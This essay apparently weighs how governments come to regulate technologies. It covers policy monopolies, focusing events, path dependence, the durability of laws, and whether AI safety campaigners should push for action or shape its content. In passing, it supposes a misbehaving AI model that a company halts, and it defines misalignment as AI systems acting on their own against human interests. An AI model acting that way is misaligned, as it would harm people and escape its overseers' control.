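Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to explain the quiet periods as well as the bursts. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) starts from the fact that governments, like people, have limited attention. Congress and the president can deal with only a few prominent issues at a time, so they leave thousands of others to small communities of specialists.

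Sometimes one interest dominates such a community, which Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. It usually depends on a simple, attractive idea of what the policy is for. While outsiders accept the idea, the specialists make small adjustments and resist large ones. If critics change how people see the issue, politicians who had left it alone begin to think it is their business too, and large changes can follow quickly.

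Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recall in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* that Americans in 1955 expected nuclear power to produce electricity "too cheap to meter". Two decades later, they were just as sure that it was dangerous, although the technology had changed much less than its reputation.

The claim that governments regulate frightening technologies by default has a problem. Nobody is certain in advance which technologies will frighten people, or when, and critics often spend years changing a technology's image. People looking back may see only a frightening technology and the government's response.

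The cause of a burst can also be hard to identify. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings all rose at about the same time, while riots broke out in many American cities. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say they can't identify the main cause, because each kind of attention reinforced the others. They compare such changes to a sandpile, where adding one grain at a time eventually causes a landslide. On this view, a large policy change can happen without a large event just before it.

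### Which disasters lead to law

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or near miss that puts an issue on the political agenda. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to learn why some of these events change policy and others don't.

Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. What happens next depends partly on organised groups, which often try to expand or contain the issue. Signé summarises three conditions that affect the outcome: whether the public already cares, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether groups are ready to mobilise.

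Organised groups helped determine whether earthquakes and hurricanes led to new policy in the United States. In lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland models the attention a disaster receives as depending on media coverage, deaths and damage, the area affected, how many people speak up about it, and their attitude to existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, which he attributes to there being more politics in earthquakes. Seismologists and engineers had long pressed for a federal programme to reduce earthquake damage, and Congress created one in 1977, six years after a deadly earthquake near Los Angeles. For much of this period, no comparable group pressed for action on hurricanes, so even very destructive storms tended to produce relief money more than new policy.

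The contrast between oil spills and nuclear accidents has more to do with how clear the harm was. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, everyone could see the oil and knew whose ship it was. Congress had been stuck on bills about spill liability since the 1970s, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 also received enormous attention, but people disagreed about what it meant. Opponents of nuclear power saw a near catastrophe, while the industry could answer that the containment building had held and nobody had died. The existing regulator responded with much stricter requirements, but Congress didn't pass an overhaul comparable to the oil law.

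This is good evidence for the claim in *The current bottleneck is political will* that a crisis moves officials mainly when somebody has prepared them for it. The evidence doesn't show how much the preparation adds, because groups may organise where they already expect to succeed. But an organised group can offer officials an explanation and a draft bill within days, while its opponents are still playing down the event. An AI accident might resemble Three Mile Island more than the *Exxon Valdez*. A company could truthfully say it had stopped a misbehaving model before anyone was hurt, and experts might argue for months about what the model had been trying to do.

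### How long might AI take?

By 4 December 2026, just over four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, there was still no general federal law on frontier AI safety. If we count from that release, this is not unusually slow. A law would come in 2030 if it took as long as it did for aviation, in 2039 if it took as long as for nanotechnology, and in 2080 if it took as long as for car safety.

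Barnett predicted that the United States would act by 2035, which looks reasonable given this range. But if the decisive years are the late 2020s, as Aschenbrenner thinks, most of these delays are too long. In that case, the fact that governments will act eventually would be no reason to stop pushing for rules now.

There are serious reasons to expect governments to respond to AI faster than they did to cars. Hundreds of millions of people use AI directly, and armed forces want it. Social media also makes attention rise faster than in Kingdon's time. The White House's quick change of course after Mythos also supports this expectation.

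However, governments can be slow to respond even to a highly visible technology. Few technologies have been more visible than cars, and by the mid-1960s they were involved in around 50,000 American deaths a year. Those deaths came a few at a time, and people had got used to them. A popular technology also gains customers, workers and investors who may oppose strict rules. Signé notes that social media draws attention faster but also shortens attention spans, so opportunities to regulate may come and pass sooner.

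The public may also direct politicians' attention to a different part of the problem. Signé reports a 2024 study in which Schiff found that attention to AI in Congress followed public attention on social media when people discussed AI's economic effects, but not when they discussed its ethics. The result may not apply to catastrophic risk, which isn't quite the same subject as ethics. But it fits the data-centre votes, in which concern about electricity prices and water led to limits on buildings. Politicians and experts can miss the main danger too. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* recalls that early authorities worried that train passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour, but neglected the much greater danger of exploding pressure vessels.

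Military value is a stronger reason to expect governments to act quickly, since nuclear technology had the shortest delay of the eight technologies. But the government had built the bomb itself, after a slow start, and had used it before Congress acted. Hatz lists several ways AI differs from nuclear technology: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies do much of the work, and outsiders find it hard to detect. The 1946 law also shows that a government can take control of a technology quickly without putting safety first.

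Nuclear history also shows how a technology's military value can stop a safety proposal. Hatz describes 1944 to 1951 as a short period when governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive. One was the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations. It would have given an international organisation control of bomb materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. According to research that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The bomb had led governments to consider such a plan, but the military advantage it gave also made the two sides unwilling to trust each other.

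How closely AI will follow the nuclear case may depend on how much it costs to build. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks international controls like those on nuclear technology could suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical equipment that governments can monitor. Today's frontier models mostly fit the last two conditions, because companies train them on huge clusters of chips. Vermeer considers genetic engineering a better model for dangerous AI that many people can obtain. If small groups become able to train or copy the most dangerous systems cheaply, the more relevant case will be recombinant DNA, where scientists had to do much of the early work on the rules themselves.

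## Do early policy decisions last?

Shaping the content of early AI rules is worth more if the rules last or later governments copy them. Research on American policy suggests that many decisions last for decades, although legislators often rewrite the details and cut the budgets. AI policy is too new to test over decades, but one presidential order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, and its best-known number is now in state law.

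### How a choice becomes hard to reverse

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) uses "path dependence" only for processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder. People often use the term more loosely, to mean little more than that history matters.

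He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the urn holds r red balls and b black ones at some point, then

chance that the next ball is red = r / (r + b).

The current fraction of red balls in the urn is also the fraction to expect at the end. It starts at 1/2, and drawing a red ball first raises it to 2/3, a change of about 17 percentage points. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, drawing another red ball raises it only from 50% to about 50.5%.

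The early draws matter most, but they are random, so nobody can predict the final mix at the start. Policymakers do choose their early steps, but they can't foresee much of what companies, courts and agencies will build on them. Path dependence therefore makes early work more important and its results harder to predict.

Pierson borrows four mechanisms from the economist Brian Arthur, who used them to explain why one technology beats another:

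- Set-up costs: a new system is expensive to start, so people who have paid for one prefer to keep using it.
- Learning: people get better at using a system with practice, and would have to start again with a different one.
- Coordination: a system becomes more useful as other people adopt it and build things that fit it, as they built roads and fuel stations for cars.
- Adaptive expectations: people back the option they expect to win, which helps it to win.

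An AI company that has hired staff and built software to report incidents under one law will probably want the next law to require the same reports.

Groups also form around a policy and defend it. Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, explains that a new law often gives a small group large benefits while everyone else loses a little and hardly notices. Repeal would impose a large loss on people who are already organised, for a small gain to people who aren't. Pierson adds that people who win political authority can use it to change the rules in their favour and so gain more.

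He thinks mistakes are harder to correct in politics than in business. A company with a bad product loses customers to competitors, but a badly designed agency rarely has competitors. Voters can't easily tell which policy caused which result. Politicians tend to think about the near future, and most political institutions make it easier to block a change than to pass one.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that path dependence has major consequences only if somebody could have known at the time that another option was better. They argue that investors usually spot the better option in such cases because they can profit from it. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better public institution or raise venture capital for it, so this protection is much weaker in politics. But he accepts that the mistakes that matter to policymakers, as opposed to historians, are probably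 the avoidable ones. That is a problem for people who want to shape AI rules early, because they too need to know in advance which rule is better.

### A copyright rule that stayed

Barnett cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 as an example of legislators getting a new technology wrong. Section 1201 forbids people to bypass the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, or to supply tools for doing so. Congress wanted to protect films, music and software from online copying, and to carry out a 1996 copyright treaty. But apart from narrow exceptions, the ban also covers people who break a lock for a lawful purpose, such as repairing a device they own.

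Companies soon used the ban against things that had little to do with piracy. Lexmark, a printer maker, sued a company whose chips let people use other firms' toner cartridges, and Chamberlain sued the maker of a universal remote control for garage doors. Both lost in the appeal courts in 2004. In 2001, recording industry representatives warned Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, that he might face legal action if he presented a paper on weaknesses in music watermarks.

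Congress had foreseen some of these problems and allowed the Librarian of Congress to exempt particular uses every three years, but supporters of an exemption have to seek its renewal each time. In 2012 the Librarian let an exemption for unlocking mobile phones lapse. More than 100,000 people petitioned the White House, and in 2014 Congress restored the exemption. Congress did not change the ban itself, and the bills to narrow it that members had been introducing since 2002 all failed. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a First Amendment challenge to the ban.

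Most of the mechanisms above seem to have helped the ban survive. Film studios and device makers built products around digital locks, and they lobby to protect them. The people the ban hurts are scattered, and most lose only a little. The United States also wrote similar bans into trade agreements, including one with Australia in 2004, so Congress can't repeal its own version without breaking promises to other countries. The exemptions may even have protected the ban by addressing the complaints that made voters angriest.

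Defenders of the ban say that studios would not have offered their films online without legal protection for the locks. Even if the ban was a clear mistake, it may be a poor basis for generalising, because people are more likely to remember bad laws that lasted than ones that Congress fixed.

### Narrow wins and narrow defeats

It is difficult to measure how much a past decision matters, since a law may survive only because people still want it. If they would have passed it later anyway, the early decision made little difference in the long run.

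Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford, got around this problem by following more than 800 state policies decided by close referendums since 1900 (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023). He included only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, which was usually 50%.

A measure that won 50.5% of the vote and one that won 49.5% probably had about the same public support and the same kinds of opponents. Rain on election day could have decided either one. The two groups of measures should therefore be alike on average, except that one group became law. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. If far more of the narrow winners are in force decades later, the main reason must be that they passed:

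effect after t years = share of narrow winners in force − share of narrow losers in force.

Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed in the first few years or decades after their defeat, and then the gap stayed fairly steady.

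Organisations that estimate the value of policy campaigns have often assumed that a win brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff thinks a win probably adds at least 100 years in force on average. One commenter objected that some organisations use five years as a rough allowance for policies that stop mattering while they are still law. That is a reasonable defence of the figure, but Freitas-Groff still thinks it is too low by a factor of ten for most issues.

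He found similar results across policy topics and political leanings, and for both important and trivial policies. His smaller samples of legislation and of non-U.S. referendums also looked similar, though proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form.

A campaign can have a larger effect than a vote, because supporters of a failed measure often try again. Freitas-Groff estimates that one successful campaign raises the chance of having the policy later by around 60 percentage points if nobody else would have taken up the cause. The effect of passing a policy is about a quarter smaller after 100 years for policies with more than 55% support, since those are more likely to pass eventually anyway. Someone who believes AI safety rules are popular and bound to come should therefore expect passing them early to matter less.

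Freitas-Groff's explanation for all this differs from Pierson's. He found no evidence that policies create their own support or that people change their minds after a vote. The data fit better with the idea that a referendum makes people care about an issue for a few months, and then they stop thinking about it, so whatever they decided stays in place. Policies that affected more people, or had more news coverage beforehand, lasted somewhat less well.

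If he is right, growing public attention to AI makes early rules less likely to last. A technical definition that only lawyers read may last for decades, and probably has a better chance of doing so than a rule on a question that dominates the next election.

The study also compares having a policy with not having it, whereas most work on policy content is about choosing between two versions of a policy. Freitas-Groff counts a policy as surviving if some version of it is in force, so his results can't show whether a particular clause lasts. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) looked at how towns revised land-preservation measures after voters rejected them. It found no systematic pattern in the revisions, but voters appeared to respond well to the changes towns made. Wording can evidently affect whether a measure passes, but research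 on amendments is needed to show how long the wording lasts.

### What Congress rewrites

*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examines why Congress amends some major laws soon after passing them and leaves others untouched. It finds that laws from strong, unified coalitions are more durable than laws from diverse ones. Divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate at the time of passage both make a law less durable. Maltzman and Shipan expected this because a united majority can protect what it wants from later change.

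Their later project report, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, confirms that Congress amends laws sooner when they were passed under divided government. The project's description also suggests that doubts about whether a law will last can weaken it, because companies that expect Congress to change or repeal it soon have less reason to spend money on complying. On this evidence, a frontier AI law passed under divided government would be easier to amend than most laws.

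*The roots of legislative durability* (Whyman, 2016) offers some hope for a law like that. Whyman recorded how long each of the 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012 survived, and found that the most durable were ones lawmakers had deliberated at length. She argues that compromise also helps. A careful compromise differs from a vague one that two hostile parties accept because neither can get what it wants, so her argument need not conflict with Maltzman and Shipan's findings. She also followed single provisions, while they followed whole laws, and a law can count as amended even when most of its provisions are unchanged.

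Complete repeal is much rarer than amendment. Ragusa and Nate Birkhead classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years and found that repeals were the type least likely to pass either chamber, partly because they leave little to bargain over. Supporters of a new law can adjust it or trade votes until they have a majority, but a repeal brings back the earlier policy.

Congress is most likely to repeal a law within ten years of passing it, and the chance then drops sharply. Repeal is more likely when the majority party is united and has just returned to power after a long time in the minority. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), which covers major repeals from 1877 to 2012, likewise finds that they become more likely as voters remove the politicians who passed the law. Tax laws and wartime laws are among the most likely to be repealed. Ragusa found little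 evidence that Congress repeals laws because they work badly, so legislators may not fix a faulty AI law later.

Not all early policies last. Econlib's *the 1989 repeal of an entitlement* describes how Congress repealed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act the year after passing it, when many older people learned they would have to pay for the new benefits themselves and complained loudly. Congress can also cut major parts of a law without repealing it. Ragusa wrote after the 2024 election that the Inflation Reduction Act, with its subsidies for clean energy, had a good chance of surviving. The act remains law, but in July 2025 Congress ended several of those subsidies early.

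Government programmes are less durable than laws. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that Congress often restructures and ends federal programmes, and is most likely to do so when its party make-up differs greatly from that of the Congress that created them. The researchers followed all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to University of Chicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The number of programmes that ended rose sharply in President Reagan's first year.

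These findings are consistent with Freitas-Groff's. Most programmes need money every year, which gives their opponents a regular chance to cut them. A ban or a definition needs little funding and stays in force until its opponents can assemble a majority to change it.

Government agencies also disappear more often than their reputation suggests. *Confronting the Myth of Agency Immortality* criticises an influential earlier study for looking only at agencies inside cabinet departments, which may have led it to underestimate how many agencies disappear. *Political learning from rare events* uses data on agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and finds that the risk of termination doesn't simply fall with age. Its explanation is that politicians close an agency only after they have had time to learn what it does. An agency that has survived its first year or two may therefore not have reached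 its period of greatest risk.

### What survived of Biden's order

President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

By then the number had spread to California. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The bill used 10^26 operations as its threshold, and a later version added a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought a model's size and cost were poor guides to its risks. A year later he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53,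 which imposes lighter duties but uses the same number, and applies its strictest rules only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill included the 10^26 threshold and a $100 million cost test like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53, signed it in December, and said it built on California's framework. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq.

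The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after the order, survived in a changed form. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its work shifted towards national security and American competitiveness. It stayed in the department, kept its relationships with AI companies, and was testing frontier models for the Trump administration a year later. But the change of purpose matters, because someone who had helped create the institute to study loss of control over AI would have ended up with an office that mostly tests for cyber and weapons risks.

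Safety frameworks for AI companies became a legal requirement in stages. Anthropic published the first well-known one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. Each sets out what dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments to publish one. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, though it is unclear how strictly the state will enforce this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar provision.

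The EU's rules for high-risk AI show that a law can stay in place while its requirements are postponed. These rules cover AI for purposes such as hiring, lending and policing. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

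The EU postponed the duties without otherwise changing them, but the delay may still weaken them. Companies that had prepared early got less for their money than those that had waited. If businesses expect the EU to postpone difficult rules again, fewer will be ready in December 2027, which will strengthen the case for another delay.

| Early decision | What lasted | What didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | Its threshold, as a template for state laws | The order and its reporting duties |
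| US AI Safety Institute | The organisation and its testing | Its name and part of its purpose |
| Company safety frameworks | The template, now a legal duty | Companies' freedom to publish nothing |
| EU high-risk duties | The legal text | The original start dates |

So far, templates have been the most durable early policy decisions, and legal acts by a president the least. That fits the research fairly well, since one person can revoke an order in a day but not an idea that several legislatures have already borrowed. But there are only a few cases, and the parts of Biden's order that survived are easier to notice than the parts that vanished.

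### Did legislators copy, or think alike?

State legislators may have copied the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order, or they may have reached it separately because they had the same problem and the same advisers. If they would have chosen it anyway, the order made no difference to that choice, however closely their laws resemble it.

The evidence for copying is strong at each step. SB 53 defines a frontier model in almost exactly the order's words, down to "integer or floating-point operations". Wiener wrote both California bills, and Hochul openly used the second as her model. EU negotiators, working on the same problem at about the same time as Biden's officials, also chose a threshold based on computing power, but set it at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the order's. The problem seems to have led both governments to measure computing power, but it didn't require a particular number.

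However, the number may not have originated with Biden's officials. Markus Anderljung and colleagues had already offered 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold in a July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation. State legislators could have found the number there, or heard it from the same researchers. This weakens the claim that the order itself had a lasting effect, but it strengthens the claim that outsiders can shape the content of policy, since two large states put a number that researchers had suggested into law. Whether the number was a good one is less clear, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing.

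The evidence of copying is even clearer for safety frameworks. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. Companies that had already paid to set up frameworks had less reason to resist the law, and some reason to welcome it if it imposed the same costs on competitors. Legislators may also have had few other templates to choose from. But the law kept a weakness of the voluntary frameworks, because each company still decides how demanding its own framework is.

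A common cause probably explains CAISI's survival better than the lasting influence of an early decision does, since officials alarmed by Mythos would have wanted somebody to test models anyway. The earlier decision gave them a head start of perhaps a year, which could be valuable in an emergency even though it isn't an effect that lasts for decades.

### Does AI change too quickly for this to apply?

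Most of the policies in these studies covered subjects that change slowly, such as taxes and public spending. A tax rule from 1926 can still work roughly as intended. But a threshold based on computing power could remain law for a century yet stop identifying the dangerous models within five years. It would then count as persistent in Freitas-Groff's data but have no useful effect.

Attention to AI is also unlikely to fade after the first laws pass, because each striking new model or accident gives legislators a reason to reopen the subject. All the AI laws discussed here are well within the first ten years after passage, when Ragusa finds repeal most likely, and a federal preemption law could displace several state laws at once. Someone who used the 100-year estimates to predict what will happen to SB 53 would be overconfident.

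But AI rules may not need to last nearly a century. If the most dangerous period is from 2027 to 2032, a rule adopted in 2026 has to survive only six years to cover all of it. Over so short a period, passing a rule probably makes more difference than the long-run figures suggest, because supporters of failed proposals have had less time to try again. A bad rule is also more worrying. Congress took about two years just to restore the phone-unlocking exemption, and a delay that long would use up a third of the period.

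In a 2025 essay on persistent path dependence, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that some decisions made this century might shape the future more or less permanently. He says past decisions fade because rulers die, new generations disagree with old ones, and institutions drift from their founders' aims. Advanced AI could remove many of these causes of change. An AI system doesn't age, and people could copy it exactly and use it to enforce a constitution for as long as the hardware lasts. If most future workers and officials are AI systems, whoever designs them chooses many of the next generation's values.

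The philosopher David Thorstad had already challenged this kind of reasoning, arguing that the effects of most actions fade quickly and that people can rarely predict whether the lasting ones will be good or bad. MacAskill answers the first point by describing new ways in which effects might last, but his answer to the second is weaker. Even if some arrangement becomes permanent, a person drafting a law in 2026 may have no idea which clause will influence it. MacAskill's argument also assumes that people will learn to build AI systems that reliably keep to the goals they are given, which nobody can yet do.

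MacAskill's argument applies best to decisions about who may direct the most powerful AI systems and what those systems must refuse to do. It has little bearing on reporting deadlines or thresholds, which later governments can change by ordinary means. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance is a small example of a decision about control. Officials and the company argued over contract terms, and Congress had passed no statute to settle the matter.

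## Is it worth pushing governments to act if they will act anyway?

Pushing governments to act can be worthwhile even if they will probably act anyway, as long as the policy they adopt is likely to do some good. Shaping a policy can also be worthwhile when its adoption is far from certain. Much of the dispute over generic advocacy is about whether a badly designed rule is better than none.

### Comparing the two kinds of work

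A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates the comparison. Take one kind of government action, such as a binding US safety rule for frontier models, and the latest date at which it would still help. Then let

- p be the chance that the government acts by that date,
- g be the chance that the action is well designed, if it happens,
- V_g be the value of well-designed action compared with none, and
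- V_b be the value of badly designed action compared with none.

Generic advocacy raises p by some amount, Δp. It doesn't favour any particular design, so the extra chance of action is a chance of getting an average rule:

value of generic advocacy = Δp × [g × V_g + (1 − g) × V_b].

If p is the chance that a government would act anyway, the amount advocates can add to it, Δp, is at most 1 − p. When the government is already 90% likely to act, they can add no more than ten percentage points.

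Content work raises g by some amount, Δg. It helps only if the government acts, and the gain is the difference between a good rule and a bad one:

value of content work = p × Δg × (V_g − V_b).

Suppose the chance that government acts (p) is 0.9, the chance that the resulting rule is good (g) is 0.3, and a good rule is worth 100 and a harmful one −20. An average rule is then worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−20) = 16. Raising p by 0.05 gains 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, while improving the content of rules enough to raise g by 0.05 gains 0.9 × 0.05 × 120 = 5.4, nearly seven times as much.

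Now suppose that even a bad rule is fairly useful, with a value of 60. An average rule is then worth 72, so generic advocacy gains 3.6. Content work gains 1.8, because a good rule is now only 40 better than a bad one. The ranking has reversed, although the government is as likely to act as before.

The table gives the value of a five-point improvement for other cases, keeping g at 0.3 and V_g at 100.

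| Value of a bad rule | Generic advocacy | Content work if p = 0.9 | Content work if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −0.25 | 6.75 | 3.0 |
| −20 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 2.55 | 3.15 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

If a bad rule is worth −20, content work is better whenever the chance of action is above about 13%. People who think bad rules do harm can therefore prefer content work without believing that action is inevitable. If a bad rule is worth 60, generic advocacy is better however likely action is, provided there is still room to raise that likelihood by five points. The choice depends on the chance of action only for values in between, such as 30.

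A high chance of action therefore supports working on content only if bad action would also be much worse than good action. With p at 0.9, a bad rule has to be worth less than 37.5, or about three-eighths as much as a good one. Barnett's argument had both parts, since he expected governments to act and worried more about hasty rules than about having none.

Equal improvements in p and g may not take equal effort, though. When p is 0.9 and g is 0.3, a five-point rise in p removes half of the remaining chance of inaction, while a five-point rise in g removes only a fourteenth of the remaining chance of a bad design. If the same effort closed a tenth of either gap, work on content would again add more value, even with a bad rule worth 60: about 2.5, compared with 0.7 for raising p. On the other hand, companies that have accepted that some law will pass may fight hardest over its details, which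 would make each point of g harder to gain. Nobody has good estimates of how much effort either takes.

The model also omits some effects of campaigning. A campaign might bring a rule forward from 2031 to 2028, but if the date that matters is 2032, the model does not count the three extra years of protection. This is a serious omission, given how long some earlier technologies went unregulated. The model also leaves out the possibility that campaigners could get a stronger version of a rule that was coming anyway.

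Most importantly, political will can change which designs can pass. In the first example, a campaign that raised p by five points and g by four would be worth about as much as the content work. If it instead lowered g by one point while raising p by five, it would do slightly more harm than good. The effect of public pressure on the quality of the rules may therefore matter more than its effect on how likely they are.

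### Would a bad rule be worse than none?

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that what governments do by default will make AI more dangerous. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall outside any one country and after the next election, so he expects politicians to neglect it, as they neglect public debt and climate change. Governments also want AI for their armed forces. They regulated nuclear technology strictly, but they built enormous arsenals while the civilian industry stagnated. Finally, they tend to protect small, well-organised groups over everyone else.

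He thinks that even very successful advocates can't easily escape these incentives, because politicians will use fear of AI to promote their own projects. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman of his warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs." Other senators asked about royalties for local news and for the country singer Garth Brooks.

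In the model, this means g is low and V_b is negative. If only one rule in ten were well designed and bad rules were worth −20, the average rule would be worth −8, and a successful push for action would, on average, make things worse.

Events since 2024 partly support Tabarrok. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about removing the company's restrictions on military use, much as he would have predicted. But he also wrote that no government was ready to consider rules on misalignment, meaning AI systems that act on their own against human interests. In December 2026, the White House sought voluntary controls from companies that deal with something close to that problem.

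Several readers answered him in the comments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that advocates already know how often regulation goes wrong. He said they argue that "we have to try," because a world that doesn't regulate artificial general intelligence is in even more danger. He compared this to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise.

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, distrusted this reasoning. He argued that if you think the world is probably doomed, your best hope is that you are wrong, so you should avoid drastic actions that could ruin things if you are. He thought the controls the most pessimistic people want carried a real risk of causing totalitarianism, or of handing AI to governments that would be worse than companies at making it safe. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% might therefore no longer be natural allies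 of people who put it above 80%.

Kokotajlo's position on campaigning was closer to Tabarrok's than this exchange suggests. He wrote that he would not use a megaphone to demand more regulation in general. He had told Ngo that capture, in which companies bend a regulator to their own interests, was the most likely outcome, and it made him question whether his work was helping. He wanted specific measures. At a minimum, developers would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do and publish their reasons for believing those systems have the intended goals. The most far-reaching measure was a United Nations project that would carry out all research on artificial general intelligence, with member countries voting on each major training run.

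The model takes V_g as given, but people disagree about it too. Barnett pointed out in the same discussion that if AI would save lives, delaying it would let people die. About 0.7% of people die each year. On the generous assumption that AI would have saved all of them, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points to help people alive today. Kokotajlo thought a pause at the right moment would do far more than that, improving the odds by at least ten points. Barnett estimated the whole risk at not much above 10%, so he could hardly expect any policy to reduce it by that much.

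Jason Green-Lowe's view of bad rules is nearly the opposite of Tabarrok's. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for strong safety laws until it closed in 2025. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), he argues that almost any safety regulation would be better than leaving American developers essentially unregulated. He estimates that even the strict regime his group proposed would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. He calculates that regulation with a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths would be worth $1 trillion, if each life is valued at $1 million.

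This calculation is persuasive only if rules are very unlikely to *cause* a catastrophe. A 0.1% chance that a rule leads to a disaster of the same size would cancel the whole benefit, and Ngo was worried about that kind of risk. Green-Lowe answers that the worst outcomes are improbable and that good drafting can make them less likely. For instance, his group's model bill would have required the regulator to publish any exceptions it granted. He also doubts that modest rules would lead to nationalisation, since the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the steel mills even during a war.

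His argument was stronger in 2025 than at the end of 2026, because several states now have binding rules that a federal law could displace. A law that required only a short safety report but blocked California's SB 53 might leave the country worse off than no new law at all. Since the Fable 5 suspension, however, having no law may mean that officials improvise unpublished directives for one company at a time instead of leaving developers alone, and even a mediocre statute might be better than such directives. Whether a bad law is better than none therefore depends on what the government would do without one.

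### Does pressure improve the rules or spoil them?

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, argued for public advocacy in 2023. She said people worried about AI had relied too much on an "inside game" of research, policy posts and jobs at AI companies. They had left out the "outside game" of protests and public campaigns, although polls showed that the public was already worried. She noted that animal welfare groups use both, and that a meat company is more willing to negotiate with a moderate group when a radical one is filming inside its farms.

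In Elmore's view, advocates show that people want a problem solved, and legislators and specialists then write the law. She still made a specific demand, for a global pause on frontier development until it is safe to proceed. She chose it partly because a short message is hard to misunderstand and most versions of a pause that officials might adopt would protect the public. Kokotajlo doubted that a pause would happen, but he thought companies would find it harder to capture than a more complicated rule. A simple demand can therefore reduce the risk of a badly designed policy, as well as making action more likely.

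Elmore also wanted to shift the burden of proof. At the time, critics had to show that a model was dangerous, and she wanted companies to have to show that it was safe. If the public came to expect this, she thought, licensing and other measures short of a pause would also become easier to pass. That would widen the range of possible designs, an effect the simple model omits.

Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, accepts that government action is inevitable but draws the opposite conclusion to Barnett's. He told Transformer, in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that organised constituencies will shape what it passes. On this view, mobilising people is a way to influence what the law says, because legislators have little reason to take a drafter's advice over a lobbyist's unless voters support it. The lobbyists are well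 funded; Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI super PACs, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026 and claimed to have raised $140 million.

The danger is that a mass movement will ask for the wrong things. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports Leicht's fear that people with other complaints will take over a popular AI safety movement and leave it promoting misguided or impractical proposals. A former climate activist who now works on AI safety said the two sides already disagree about data centres' water use. The 2026 votes on data centres give this worry some support, because they did nothing about how models behave.

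*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, that weakens one version of the worry. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about more immediate harms, so it seems that people can worry about both. A bill still might not cover both, because legislators have to decide what to trade away.

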